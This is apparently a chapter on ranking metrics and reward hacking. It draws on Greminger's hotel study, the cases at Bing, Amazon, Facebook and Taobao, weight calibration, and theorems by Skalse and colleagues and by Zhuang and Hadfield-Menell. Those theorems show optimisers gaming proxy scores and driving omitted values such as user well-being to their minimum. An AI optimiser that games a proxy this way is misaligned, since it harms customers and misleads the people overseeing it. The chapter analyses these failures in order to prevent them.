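In a study accepted by *Management Science*, Greminger used 51,510 of these randomised searches from 2012 and 2013. The data include only searches with at least one click. These returned 26 hotels on average, and 8 per cent ended in a booking. Greminger estimated how much moving up one position improved a hotel's chances of a click and of a booking, and how that improvement varied with price and other features such as star rating and review score.

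Moving an average hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.8 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the average click rate. Its chance of a booking rose by a similar proportion. Cheaper hotels gained considerably more than expensive ones with otherwise average features.

| Gain from moving up one position (percentage points) | Cheap hotel (10th percentile of price) | Expensive hotel (90th percentile) |
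|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.19 | Below 0.07 |
| Chance of a booking | 0.013 | About 0.0025 |

The pattern held when Greminger compared each hotel only with itself at different prices, so hidden differences in quality between hotels are unlikely to explain it. Hotels that people were more likely to choose at any position also gained more from moving up. This is probably because many customers stop scrolling before they reach the bottom, so a low position loses more bookings for a hotel that appeals to most people than for an unappealing one.

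These figures mean that promoting a cheap hotel can increase revenue. The cheap hotel gains about five times as many bookings from each step up the ranking as the expensive hotel does, so the expensive hotel would have to cost about five times as much to gain the same revenue.

To compare whole rankings, Greminger built a model of how customers scroll, click and book, and fitted it to 11,467 randomised searches in the fifty most popular destinations. He then designed two rankings and simulated their effects. The first orders hotels by how much a customer can expect to gain from discovering each one. It is meant to maximise consumer welfare (the value customers get from their choice minus the effort of searching), and it also comes close to maximising the number of bookings. The second maximises revenue and fills the list from the bottom up. It tries every hotel in the last position, keeps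 the one that leaves total revenue highest, and does the same for the position above.

The table compares both with a random order and includes the ranking that Expedia used at the time.

| Change from random order | Expedia's ranking | Ranking for consumer welfare | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
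| Welfare per customer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Both new rankings produced more revenue, bookings and consumer welfare than a random order or Expedia's own ranking. The welfare ranking steered people towards cheaper hotels and still raised revenue, because the additional bookings more than made up for the lower prices. The revenue ranking produced about three quarters of the welfare gain, though it wasn't designed to raise welfare. It also earned substantially more than listing the most expensive hotels first.

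These results come from simulations, and earlier work on the same data found sharper conflicts between revenue and value to customers. Ursu's model predicted that ranking hotels by their value to customers would reduce revenue in three of the four destinations she studied. Greminger attributes the difference to her model's assumption that customers see the whole list at once. Models that assume this underestimate how much a higher position increases bookings. His own model fits the bookings better, though it fits the clicks less well. Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2014) support his conclusion in *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*. Using about a million sessions from the travel site Travelocity and randomised experiments on a hotel search engine, they found that ranking hotels by their value to customers could significantly increase the search engine's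 revenue.

Neither of Greminger's rankings rewarded clicks, so the study does not show that a click bonus is harmless. Greminger also assumed that the platform earns a fixed percentage of each booking. A retailer whose margins vary by product could face larger conflicts between revenue, profit and customers' interests.

Purchases are the best available guide to whether a cheap item serves customers. The next table shows the $2 and $15 items again, each displayed 20,000 times and scored with the default weights. It adds a second $2 item that gets as many clicks as the first but disappoints the people who click on it, so only one click in a thousand leads to a purchase.

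| | Clicks | Sales | Revenue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 item | 5,000 | 25 | $375 | 875 |
| $2 item that customers like | 10,000 | 50 | $100 | 1,100 |
| $2 item that disappoints | 10,000 | 10 | $20 | 1,020 |

Twice as many customers buy the good $2 item as buy the $15 one. If the two do the same job, customers are better off with the cheap one, which saves each buyer $13. But the shop takes in $275 less. Promoting the cheap item is therefore reward hacking if revenue is the true objective, but may not be if the objective is the number of satisfied customers. A shop that has chosen to compete on price, as Taobao did with its low-price ranking, could reasonably accept the lower revenue.

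If the items serve different purposes, the extra sales are weaker evidence that shoppers found what they wanted. When someone searches for a dog bed but buys only a $2 toy, the purchase counts as a sale even though they didn't get a bed.

The disappointing item sells less than half as often as the $15 item and brings in about a twentieth of the revenue, yet it has a higher score. Its score is also only 7 per cent below that of the good $2 item, because both get most of their points from clicks. An optimiser with these weights would rank the disappointing item above the good $2 one if it attracted about 8 per cent more clicks.

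## Documented cases in shops, search engines and feeds

The litter and the $2 item are worked examples with simulated or invented numbers. The following cases come from real companies.

| Case | What rose | What fell | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, bug in an experiment | Searches and revenue per user | Quality of results | Poor metrics, exposed by accident |
| Amazon, pop-up ads | Short-term revenue | Long-term revenue, customer satisfaction | People choosing a poor score |
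| Amazon, ads in search results | Advertising revenue | Relevance, purchase rates | Allegation |
| Facebook, 2018 feed weights | Comments (slower decline), daily users | Users' opinion of their feeds | Optimiser gaming a score, which people then kept |
| Taobao, price rating | Traffic to cheaper goods | Merchants' margins | People choosing a poor score |

### Bing: worse results, better numbers

The clearest evidence is from Microsoft's search engine Bing, because it comes from a controlled experiment. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that when a bug gave some users very poor search results, distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent.

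Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug looked like a success on both. Users searched more because the first results had not answered their questions. They also clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant beside the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more at first, but loses customers to competitors over time.

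To explain why the number of queries misleads, they split it into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenters decide how many users see each version, so the number of users cannot measure success. Satisfied people come back, so more sessions per user is a good sign. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, because someone who finds the answer at once needs only one query.

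Suppose someone visits Bing ten times a month and searches twice each time, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results reduce the visits to nine but raise the searches per visit to 2.5, Bing would record 22.5 queries, an increase of 12.5 per cent, even though the person visits less often.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall measure. Kohavi and colleagues also advise against judging experiments by revenue per user without other constraints. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a measure that weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience. They warn that focusing on revenue alone could lead a company to fill its site with ads.

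An optimiser that maximised queries or revenue would have kept the bug if it had found it, so both metrics were hackable. This case was not itself reward hacking, because no optimiser had searched for the faulty version.

Sessions per user has a weakness too, because it responds slowly. For *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) deliberately gave a worse ranking to about half of 2.2 million users of a large search engine for 47 days. Queries per session rose by over 2 per cent on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, so the worse ranking would have looked better in a three-day test. It then fell gradually, and the fall did not become statistically significant for almost two weeks.

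Song and colleagues found one measure that dropped as soon as the ranking got worse. It was the share of queries where the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. A shop that wants a quick sign of satisfaction might therefore do better to track long visits to product pages than all clicks.

The eventual loss of visits was small, partly because many popular queries kept the same top results in both groups. Users with the worse ranking searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others, a difference of 0.3 per cent.

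Gains in other metrics can easily outweigh such a small change in a score. If a new ranking raised revenue by 30 per cent and reduced active days by 0.3 per cent, the score would fall only if losing 1 per cent of active days counted as much as losing about 90 per cent of revenue. The two figures come from different experiments, and a ranking as bad as Bing's faulty one might have driven away more people. Still, adding a long-term metric to a score achieves little unless its weight is set to allow for how slowly and slightly the metric moves.

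### Amazon: pop-ups and irrelevant ads

Greg Linden (2012) wrote on his blog that the Bing paper reminded him of a problem from his time at Amazon. Pop-up ads won A/B tests there because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term satisfaction and Amazon's revenue.

Keeping the winner of each A/B test is a form of search, so the pop-ups fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, although people ran the search and chose the metric. The evidence is one person's recollection, which includes no figures.

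The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states, which are suing Amazon for maintaining illegal monopolies, allege that the company later made a similar trade on purpose. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon's search once gave priority to relevant, unpaid results, but Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, allegedly told executives to accept more "defects", Amazon's internal term for irrelevant ads.

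The FTC cites an internal study in which showing more ads reduced purchase rates and led more shoppers to abandon their searches. It also cites press reports that Amazon's engineers found a small but statistically detectable short-term drop in the number of customers who bought something. The team concluded that advertising revenue far outweighed this drop in the short term. Fortune (2023) quotes another passage from the complaint, in which senior executives agreed that "we'd be crazy not to" show more ads.

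As with the $2 item, a product that attracts clicks can displace one that more people would buy. Here, though, advertisers pay Amazon for each click. A score based on immediate revenue would count those payments correctly but omit any later loss from customers who came back less often.

The FTC alleges that Amazon lost few shoppers to rivals and that its sales kept growing at double-digit rates, and treats this as evidence of monopoly power. If this is right, the ads served Amazon's interests but harmed shoppers and sellers, so the practice would count as reward hacking only if the true objective included the interests of shoppers or sellers. Even then, the FTC attributes the practice to a decision by executives, not to an optimiser.

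Amazon rejects the allegation. In a statement published by GeekWire, it called the claim about defects "grossly misleading and taken out of context" and said its mix of paid and unpaid results reflects relevance, reviews, availability, price and delivery speed, among other factors.

The case has not yet gone to trial. Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page, says Amazon asked the judge on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of it. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to keep the planned late-March start. At the end of November, Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers. A judge is due to hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027.

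In a second lawsuit, the FTC (2026) and 22 states accused Amazon on 31 August 2026 of secretly inflating prices in its advertising auctions. Amazon replied that it ranks ads by a score that combines relevance with the advertiser's bid. It says it has given relevance more weight over time, and that about 92 per cent of the search ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid.

That figure suggests that bids alone do not decide which ad wins. It does not show that the winning ad was more relevant than the unpaid result it displaced, which is the issue in the first lawsuit. Amazon's relevance models also factor in how likely a shopper is to engage with the ad, so they may share some of a click term's weaknesses.

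Amazon also says its early unpaid rankings favoured products with many reviews and high click and purchase rates so strongly that newer, sometimes more helpful products stayed out of sight. Amazon uses this to explain why it introduced ads, so the account serves its interests. But the mechanism is plausible, because a product near the top collects more of the clicks and purchases that keep it there.

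### Facebook: 30 points for a comment

Facebook's news feed is the closest of these cases to an optimiser gaming a weighted score. Mosseri (2018), then head of the feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would prioritise posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions" between people. Facebook would predict which posts each user might want to interact with and rank those higher.

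Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve users' well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company also had a business reason, according to internal documents described in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

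Facebook measured success with a point system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Merril and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook began counting an emoji reaction five times as much as a like in 2017. Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like would suggest (Nieman Lab, 2021). But that impression could be negative, and an angry face earned as many points as a heart. A hostile comment could also earn as many points as a kind one.

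One BuzzFeed post about things white people say received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they were worth the same as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. He had an interest in complaining because Facebook's changes had cut BuzzFeed's traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists took up his concerns.

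The new ranking succeeded by some measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

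The ranking also changed what people posted. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

An ordinary A/B test would largely miss this effect. If parties and publishers write angrier posts, users with the old ranking can see them too, so the difference between the two groups understates the harm. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) calls this "exogenous feedback", meaning that the world outside the system changes in response to it. The paper also notes that Facebook adjusted hundreds of parameters several times a day, and that its data scientists could not trace harms back to the effort to increase meaningful interaction.

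The evidence for wider political effects is weaker. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by Constella Intelligence, a private firm, which found a 43 per cent increase in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society. The increase came in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism, which could have made people angrier however Facebook ranked posts. A Facebook spokesman said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

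Facebook changed the weights slowly and in parts:

- **2019:** A data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster. Staff also proposed reducing the value of emoji reactions, but Facebook dropped that idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.
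- **2020:** Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction from 5 likes to 1.5. In the spring, it also reduced a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health information. Early tests had shown that this helped to reduce the spread of false content.
- **2021:** Facebook expanded tests that gave less emphasis to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

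Staff had wanted to extend the 2020 change to other topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions that the score measured. Using the score to decide whether to correct it would block many fixes that work, because reward hacking raises the proxy and a fix will usually lower it.

Whether the feed was reward hacking depends on the objective. It fits the definition if the objective was the well-being that Zuckerberg named in public, because the ranker raised the score while many users reported a worse feed. But the ranking did roughly what the company wanted if the goal was activity on the site. The remaining harm was also the executives' choice once they knew about the side effects and kept most of the weights.

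### Taobao: more traffic for lower prices

Taobao is the closest case to a shop filling its results with cheap goods. In 2023, Trudy Dai, its chief at the time, introduced a "five-star" rating that compared each product's price with those of similar products on Taobao and other platforms. Cheaper products tended to get more traffic, according to KrASIA's *For China's e-commerce platforms, low prices are no longer enough*, a 2024 article first published by Nikkei Asia. Taobao was trying to keep customers from moving to low-price competitors such as Pinduoduo.

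In the first half of 2024, Taobao put less emphasis on the rating and introduced a "Store Experience Score" that directed traffic to merchants with good service ratings. Dao Insights' *2024* (2024) reports that revenue at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group fell by 1 per cent year on year in the second quarter, and that the group then shifted its focus to GMV.

A senior manager at Taobao gave KrASIA two reasons for the retreat: customers who come for the lowest price leave when the deals end, and very low prices put pressure on sellers and push them to other platforms. *Lowest Pricing Takes Backseat as China's E-Commerce Sites Change Tack* (Lu, Lv and Chen, 2024) reports that several years of low-price competition across the industry had driven out many merchants, particularly those with high costs.

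Gu Pei sold electronic tools on both Taobao and Pinduoduo at a profit margin of 20 to 30 per cent. She said that Pinduoduo kept asking her to lower her prices and would otherwise send her shop little traffic. Complying would have cut her margin to below 10 per cent. She instead paid Pinduoduo for more traffic, which charged her for every click, but got no more orders because people were "just looking and not buying". From late June 2024, she had more buyers on Taobao, even though she charged more there.

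Her account points to a risk for marketplaces that leave margin out of the score because outside sellers bear the losses. If the ranking rewards prices that sellers cannot afford, the platform may later lose sellers, leaving customers with fewer products. A score that counts only this week's clicks or sales would not reflect that loss.

The published figures do not show how much of the damage the star rating caused. Taobao was already giving the rating less emphasis during the quarter in which revenue fell. Chinese consumers were spending cautiously, and sales across all platforms in the mid-year "618" shopping festival fell by 7 per cent, their first drop in eight years. Generous refund policies also strained merchants. Feng reports in *Alibaba's Taobao, ByteDance's Douyin seek e-commerce price war detente with new policies* that Taobao was changing its refund policy at about the same time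 and that the price war had hit earnings.

Taobao's managers also had a legal reason to retreat. From September 2024, Chinese rules barred platforms from unreasonably restricting the prices of goods.

None of the reports describes an optimiser that surprised its owners. Taobao's managers wanted cheap products to get more traffic, and those products got it. The managers later decided that they had rewarded the wrong thing, so any mistake was in their choice of score.

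By 2026, Taobao and Tmall were testing the ranker that Zhang and colleagues describe. PPC Land reports that it raised gross merchandise value (GMV) by 0.36 per cent in a 41-day A/B test. Favouring low prices raises GMV only if they bring in enough extra sales to make up for the lower price per item, but GMV does not measure whether merchants profit from those sales.

### Why the litter case is missing

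None of these cases involves a learned ranker that promoted loss-making products to collect a strategic bonus. The closest is another allegation in the FTC complaint, about a panel in Amazon's search results that displayed recommendations from outside reviewers. After Amazon bought Ring, which makes video doorbells, Ring employees complained that the panel was showing other companies' doorbells. Amazon then allegedly blocked certain competing products from it. In searches for a type of product that Amazon also made, such as tablets, the panel appeared only if the recommendation included Amazon's product, in this case the Kindle.

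This rule worked like a very large strategic bonus for Amazon's own products, some of which, like the Echo, may have lost money on each sale. But people wrote the rule, and the head of Amazon's search team at the time argued against it. It is also unclear from the complaint whether the favoured products lost money.

It is well documented that a measured goal can improve while the result gets worse. Bing's experiment demonstrates this directly, and Facebook's internal documents show it happening in a large system with a weighted score. The evidence from shops is weaker, consisting mainly of press reports, one former employee's recollection and allegations that Amazon disputes. The evidence for the litter problem is the arithmetic of the weights. Simulated stores and experiments with AI agents can add to that evidence, but they cannot show how often the problem occurs in real shops.

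A shop could have this problem without noticing it. The score would rise, revenue might rise too, and a loss of 30 cents a bag could be hard to spot among thousands of other sales. Anyone who did notice might take it for a planned promotion. If the loss became obvious, the shop could lower the bonus the same day without finding out exactly what had happened. Kohavi and colleagues needed weeks or months of several people's time to explain each of their puzzling results.

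A shop that did investigate would have good reasons to keep quiet. A useful account would reveal its margins to suppliers and competitors, and could attract regulators in places that ban selling below cost or help people suing the company. The Facebook case became public through leaked documents, and much of the Amazon case through a lawsuit. The Bing bug is the exception, because Microsoft's own researchers published it after working out what went wrong and what to measure instead.

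## Choosing the weights, and what weights cannot fix

A shop can set each weight by estimating what that term of the score is worth, then test the weights on products whose correct order it already knows. This corrects a score that gives too much credit for sales, clicks or strategic purchases. It does not help if the score leaves out something the shop cares about, and some rankings are impossible to produce with any choice of weights.

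### Setting the weights

The terms need a common unit, and dollars of margin work well. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the shop can divide them all by β. This is what the default weights in *Relevance, Features, and Reward* amount to:

| Term | Default weight | Value in margin | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 of sales | 1.0 | $2.50 | $2.50 of benefit beyond the margin on the sale |
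| $1 of margin | 0.4 | $1.00 | True by definition |
| One strategic purchase | 2.0 | $5.00 | $5 of later margin caused by the purchase |
| One click | 0.1 | $0.25 | $0.25 of later margin caused by the click |

*Vector-Reward Multi-Objective RL*, Prytula's appendix to the textbook, treats GMV and margin as comparable because both are amounts of money. With the default weights, a dollar of GMV adds two and a half times as much to the score as a dollar of margin, which is easy to overlook because both are in the same currency.

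The next job is to remove double counting. A price is the margin plus the variable cost, c, so the revenue and margin terms together equal

(α + β)m + αc.

With the default weights, the score rises by 1.4 for each dollar of margin and by 1.0 for each dollar the shop spends to supply the product. If two products each have a $3 margin, but one costs the shop $8 and the other $18, the second scores 10 points more even though the shop earns no more from selling it.

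The simplest remedy is to drop the revenue term. A shop that values sales for a reason other than margin can keep the term at a low weight. For example, if a supplier pays a rebate of 3 cents per dollar sold and the margin figures exclude it, the revenue weight α should be 0.03 when the margin weight β is 1. The click weight should reflect only margin from later purchases, because the score already counts purchases made in the same session.

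If α is 0, β is 1 and the bonus γ equals the later margin that a litter sale causes, each product's score per sale equals what that sale is worth to the shop. The litter then outranks the cat food only if it causes more than $5 of later margin. With the default α and β, the litter ranked first once that margin reached $2.50, even with γ set correctly.

Estimates of later margin are uncertain, so the shop should check them against pairs of products it can already rank. Suppose the merchandising staff agree that the litter should rank below the cat food but above a $6 toy that earns 60 cents, and that all three sell equally often. The litter scores γ − 2, the cat food 3 and the toy 0.6, so γ must lie between 2.6 and 5. An estimate of $3 is consistent with this ranking, but if the estimate is $6, either it or the staff's judgement is wrong.

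With several unknown weights, each pair gives one linear inequality. A standard linear-programming solver can find weights that satisfy all the inequalities or prove that none exist. If none exist, some of the judgements or sales estimates are wrong, or the score is missing a term.

The shop can then vary each weight across its plausible range, re-rank a sample of past searches and look at the resulting pages. Products that appear much more often deserve attention, especially any that lose money. The last check is an experiment that measures something outside the score, such as each customer's total margin over several months. Song and colleagues' experiment with a deliberately worse ranking showed that a few days is too short.

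### A mixture that no weight produces

Varying β in the original litter and cat food example, with α at 1 and γ at 2, reveals a limit of weighted scores.

| β | Litter's score | Cat food's score | Product displayed | Margin on 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.00 | 11.00 | Litter | −$2,000 |
| 0.40 | 13.20 | 12.20 | Litter | −$2,000 |
| 0.59 | 12.82 | 12.77 | Litter | −$2,000 |
| 0.61 | 12.78 | 12.83 | Cat food | $3,000 |
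| 1.00 | 12.00 | 14.00 | Cat food | $3,000 |

Raising the weight on margin has no effect up to 0.59, but by 0.61 cat food has replaced every bag of litter.

Suppose the shop would prefer one litter sale for every four of cat food, which would earn $2,000 per thousand sales and keep its litter customers. If q is the share of sales that are litter, the average score per sale is

11 + 3β + q(3 − 5β).

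This is a straight line in q, so its highest point is at one end. The best share of litter is 100 per cent when β is below 0.6 and zero when β is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, every share has the same score, so the score does not favour 20 per cent over 90. A direct limit on litter's share of the displays would produce the mixture.

In a real shop the change would look more gradual, because customers differ. The switch comes at a β of about 0.33 for customers who are 10 per cent less likely to buy the litter than the cat food, and at about 0.85 for those who are 10 per cent more likely to buy the litter. With β at 0.5, the first group sees cat food and the second sees litter. The shop could therefore adjust β until a fifth of sales were litter, but that share would change whenever prices or purchase rates did.

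### Pareto optimal and still gamed

Analysts often compare rankings on a Pareto chart, which plots one term against another. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The outcomes of these policies form the Pareto frontier.

If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted score is always Pareto optimal. The proof is short. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected value of term i under policy π, and let wᵢ be its weight. Suppose π has the highest score but is not Pareto optimal. Then some policy π′ matches or beats it on every term and beats it on at least one. Since the weights are positive,

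Σ wᵢJᵢ(π′) > Σ wᵢJᵢ(π).

So π′ has a higher score than π, which contradicts the assumption.

This guarantee covers only the measured terms, so it does not protect against reward hacking. The litter sells for more than the cat food but earns less margin, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of the two ten-product pages in the click example, because the $2 items got more clicks and the $15 items brought in more revenue. Both pages would be on the frontier in a chart of clicks against revenue, and both would look like reasonable choices.

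A ranking that gets more clicks than any other is on the Pareto frontier, however few sales it produces. Adding more terms doesn't usually remove a gamed ranking, because it still scores highest on the term being gamed. A Pareto chart can show that an optimiser is missing chances to improve one term without worsening another, but to reveal a gamed score it needs an axis for something the score leaves out, such as margin over six months.

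### Products that no weights select

A weighted score can also miss Pareto optimal options altogether. Suppose the shop adds an own-brand litter that sells for $11.40 and earns 50 cents. The example leaves out the strategic bonus and assumes all three products sell equally often.

| Product | Revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Litter | $12.00 | −$2.00 |
| Own-brand litter | $11.40 | $0.50 |
| Cat food | $11.00 | $3.00 |

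All three products are Pareto optimal. With α at 1, the own-brand litter outscores the other litter only if β is above 0.24, and the cat food only if β is below 0.16. No value of β meets both conditions, so the optimiser will never put the own-brand litter first. Prytula calls such options unsupported. They lie below the straight line that joins their neighbours on the frontier.

*Multi-Label Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem for product search at Amazon. It examines the weighted Chebyshev method as one alternative, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall instead of maximising a sum. In the example, the own-brand litter falls $0.60 short of the best revenue and $2.50 short of the best margin. With a weight of 5 on revenue and 1 on margin, its weighted shortfalls are 3 and 2.5, so its largest is 3. The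 other two products each have a largest weighted shortfall of 5, so the own-brand litter ranks first.

The method's practical drawback is that each training step improves only the objective that is furthest behind, so the learner tends to swing back and forth between objectives. Setting limits on individual terms can also reach solutions where the frontier curves inward. For example, a rule that maximised revenue among products that don't lose money would choose the own-brand litter.

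Randomly showing the original litter 40 per cent of the time and the cat food 60 per cent would give the same average revenue as the own-brand litter, $11.40, and twice the margin. But a weighted score cannot select that mixture unless the two products' scores tie, for the same reason that it could not produce one litter sale for every four of cat food.

### Why almost every score can conflict with its goal

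Skalse and colleagues prove that, in most interesting cases, a shop cannot find a score that never conflicts with its true objective. With such a score, the shop could let an optimiser run without supervision. They call an objective trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two objectives equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. A stochastic policy may choose at random, for example by displaying litter in 20 per cent of searches. Their theorem states that, over all stochastic policies, two non-trivial objectives that are not equivalent are always hackable.

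The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that every situation can occur, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and the action taken. It makes no assumptions about how customers respond.

The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each objective is like a constant slope across the space of policies. If two slopes point in different directions, some change to the policy raises one objective and lowers the other. That change is possible when every stochastic policy is available.

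With only the litter and the cat food, the mixture can change in just two directions, towards more litter or towards less. If β is above 0.6, the score and the margin rank every mixture in the same order, so they are equivalent and the score is safe. Below 0.6, the two rankings are reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves more generally that when all the available policies lie along a single line, any two non-trivial objectives are either equivalent or hackable.

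A third product makes the task much harder, because the gaps between the products' scores then have to be right as well as their order. Suppose product A scores 10 points, all from margin. Product B scores 9, with 1 from margin and 8 from clicks that are worth nothing to the shop. Product C scores 0.

| Products displayed | Score | Worth to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A in every search | 10 | $10 |
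| B in every search | 9 | $1 |
| A in half of searches, C in the rest | 5 | $5 |
| C in every search | 0 | $0 |

The score ranks A, B and C correctly, yet showing B in every search scores higher than an even mixture of A and C that is worth five times as much. This does no harm if the optimiser is free to show A every time. But if a bandit had to choose between a ready-made rule that boosts B for every query and one that boosts A for half of the queries and C for the rest, it would pick the rule that boosts B.

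Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose score is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is.

The theory is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any objective and any finite set of policies that behave differently, some non-trivial and non-equivalent objective never conflicts with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by adding that the policies must not all lie along a single line. The result guarantees only that a safe score exists, so a shop still has to check its own. With eight fixed boosting rules, each applied to every search, the check involves comparing 28 pairs. If the optimiser can choose a different rule for each kind of query, the number of policies grows very quickly.

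The theorem does not show how likely a hack is or how much harm it would do. *Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement that a score never conflict with its goal "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since an optimiser may never encounter the policies that cause the conflict. They suggest ignoring conflicts that do less than a chosen amount of harm. Since no adjustment of the weights can rule out every conflict, the theorem gives a shop reason to limit what the optimiser can do and to examine the rankings it actually reaches.

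### What happens to a goal the score omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a score that omits something of value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another. An optimiser maximises a proxy score that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

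"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising a proxy that omits some attributes is certain to be harmful. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes the person's total utility below any given level. This holds for every proxy that rises continuously with the attributes it includes, so changing the positive weights on those attributes does not help.

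Their example is a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the amounts of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because the other two are harder to measure. The next table shows the optimiser's path from a starting point with high diversity and well-being, assuming that revenue stays equal to engagement quality and diversity stays equal to well-being.

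| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, which could persuade the designers that the score works. After the second row, the score keeps rising while the total value falls. The loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. Losses can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if some attribute can keep falling.

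In a shop, the limited resource is the positions on a page, and customers' trust might be an attribute that the score omits. Whether the optimiser can reduce trust to its minimum depends on how much it can change the ranking, which a small maximum boost limits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in a suitably designed score is a real gain. This requires someone to know which attributes the score omits and to hold them steady. The second is to revise the score regularly so that it includes the attributes that matter most at the time. In the example, the designers would start with revenue and quality, then switch to diversity and well-being if those fell below 5. This works if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the revisions.

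The two theorems help to separate wrong exchange rates from missing terms. Product B's 9 points come from a wrong exchange rate, and setting the click weight to zero would fix it. For an example of a missing term, suppose two bags of litter have the same price, margin, strategic flag and click rate, but customers return one of them twice as often, and the margin figures leave out the cost of returns. The two bags get the same score for each sale whatever the weights, so the shop has to add a term for returns.

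Adjusting the weights can hide the effect of a missing term for a while. If products with many clicks also tend to have many returns, lowering the click weight will reduce returns. The optimiser may still promote products that customers seldom click on but often return, and the lower click weight will not reduce those returns.

### Learning the weights from a long-term goal

Some companies have let programs choose the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the social media company ShareChat. Its ranker predicted nine kinds of behaviour, such as likes, shares and views, and added up the predictions with fixed weights. The company had first searched for the weights whose combined score correlated best with users coming back, then adjusted them by hand through repeated A/B tests.

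The new system's weights came from a three-week experiment. The researchers gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded what they did. To estimate how a new set of weights would perform, they gave more importance to users whose random weights were close to it. They then chose the set whose confidence interval had the highest lower bound. This guards against weights that look good only because a few users happened to respond well.

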